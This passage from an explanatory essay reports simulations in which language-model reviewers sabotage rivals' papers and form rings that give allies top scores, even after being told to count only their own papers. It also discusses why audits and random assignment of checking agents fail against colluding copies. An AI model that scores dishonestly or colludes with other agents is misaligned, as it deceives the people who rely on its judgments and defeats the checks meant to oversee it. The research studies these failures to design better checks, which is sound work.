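### Reviewers who compete with the authors

Alice and Bob had no reason to reject good work except the rule, but reviewers at a scientific conference may gain from doing so, because rejecting a rival's paper leaves more room for their own. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates conferences in which every agent is both author and reviewer. Four reviewers score each paper from 1 to 10, and the top 27 per cent by average score are accepted.

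Language models made the decisions in 90 of these conferences. Each conference had 50 agents and lasted 10 rounds, and in many, two groups of five agents formed rings. A reviewer could report its honest score, score a rival's paper two levels lower, or give the top score to a paper by a member of its own ring. The instructions listed these options, so the agents chose whether to use a tactic but did not have to invent one.

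The next table shows how often agents used each option when both were available. Authors could submit either a fixed number of papers or a number that rose with their past scores.

| | DeepSeek, fixed limit | DeepSeek, limit based on scores | Qwen, fixed limit | Qwen, limit based on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers outside rings mark rivals down | 12% | 20% | 13% | 11% |
| Ring members mark outsiders down | 75% | 80% | 30% | 32% |
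| Ring members give allies the top score | 94% | 95% | 96% | 98% |

Some of the extra sabotage was rational. A successful act of sabotage frees one place, which goes to another paper that would have been rejected. If 50 papers compete for that place and the saboteur wrote one of them, it gains 0.02 acceptances on average. A member of a ring of five gains 0.1 for the same risk if it counts its allies' acceptances as its own.

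Ring members kept up much of the sabotage after Li and colleagues told them to count only their own papers. DeepSeek members still marked outsiders down 39 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for other reviewers. For Qwen, the figures were 26 and 15 per cent. A simulated agent that maximised its own acceptances showed no such gap, so telling a model that it belonged to an alliance was apparently enough to make it mark outsiders down more often.

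### How far a harsh review resembles a veto

A harsh review is much weaker than a veto because other reviewers can outweigh it. Lowering a score from 8 to 5 reduces the average of four scores by 0.75, which changes the decision only if the paper was near the cutoff. But the incentive to review harshly may be stronger than the incentive to veto, because a reviewer that gets a paper rejected may win the freed place, while a member that vetoes a proposal gets the fallback.

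Averaging scores also gives colluding reviewers more power than requiring unanimous approval does. Suppose five reviewers in a pool of 100 form a ring to favour each other's papers, and each paper goes to four reviewers drawn at random. A ring member's paper has a 15 per cent chance of reaching at least one ally, and a single top score may be enough to get it accepted. If all four reviewers had to approve, the ring could guarantee acceptance only when all four were allies, which would happen about once in 3.8 million draws.

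Requiring unanimous approval would make sabotage far more damaging. If each reviewer independently blocked a rival's paper 12 per cent of the time, as DeepSeek's reviewers outside rings did, 40 per cent of papers would fail for that reason alone. Vetoes work well for checks where approving bad work is the main danger and the members gain nothing from a rejection, but they work badly for contests for limited places.

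Allowing sabotage does not necessarily harm the conference as a whole. With DeepSeek agents and a fixed limit, the total true quality of accepted papers was, surprisingly, 8 per cent higher when sabotage was allowed. This may be because the share of authors' decisions to submit nothing fell from 13 to 7 per cent.

### Size and audits

The language-model conferences were small, so Li and colleagues studied scale with 6,660 simulated conferences of numerical agents that maximise acceptances. Suppose an author has *m* allies in a pool of *A* people, and each paper gets *R* reviewers at random. The chance that at least one reviewer is an ally is at most

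*E* = *Rm*/(*A* − 1).

For a ring of 20 in a pool of 10,000, with four reviewers per paper, *E* is 0.0076. Only 0.24 per cent of the ring's papers were accepted because of an ally's inflated score.

That protection disappears when reviewers can ask for particular papers. If the organisers grant each ally's request with probability π, the chance of getting at least one ally is at least

1 − (1 − π)^m,

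however large the pool is. With 30 per cent of requests granted, 71 per cent of the ring's papers got in through inflated scores. To keep the chance of meeting an ally below 10 per cent, the organisers would have to grant fewer than 0.55 per cent of such requests.

An operator with many checking agents could use the same protection by randomly assigning whose work each one reviews. This would help little if most of the agents had learned to waive the rule, or if they were copies that behave alike, because an agent that waives the rule would then nearly always be paired with another that does.

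Audits were too rare to deter much. Each dishonest review had a 1 per cent chance of an audit, which barred the reviewer from submitting for two rounds. If an agent normally gets 0.3 papers accepted per round, roughly the rate in some of the simulations, it loses an average of 0.006 acceptances per dishonest review. A top score for an ally changed the decision on about 31 per cent of the papers that received one. On those figures, a ring pursuing its joint success would stop only if audits caught more than half of its inflated scores.

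Li and colleagues did not vary the audit rate, so the experiment gives no direct evidence of how much stricter audits would help. In simulations where agents chose their own allies, they added a separate check with a 30 per cent chance of catching a pair that had inflated each other's scores twice within five rounds. Compared with honest conferences, the total quality of accepted papers fell by 40 per cent without this check and by 35 per cent with it. Limiting each agent to about five allies reduced the loss to 0.6 per cent.

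Requests to review can also partly reveal a ring. In July 2026, the organisers of the AI conference AAAI-27 reported signs that reviewers had coordinated their requests to review each other's papers. In *CABAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 140 language-model reviewers and told some of them to collude. About three quarters of the papers that the rings targeted got an ally as a reviewer, compared with under a third when everyone behaved honestly. Allies scored those papers about two points higher than honest reviewers did.

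Collusion had a modest effect on the conference overall. When about half of the reviewers who were also authors colluded, the average score rose from 4.34 to 4.72, but the overlap between the 30 best-scoring papers and an independent grader's top 30 hardly changed.

Zhou and colleagues then tried to find the colluders from their requests alone. In a conference with 18 colluders, one method caught 15 of them but flagged 97 of the 140 reviewers. Another flagged only about four reviewers, three of whom were colluders. The colluders had asked for papers in their own field, as honest reviewers do.
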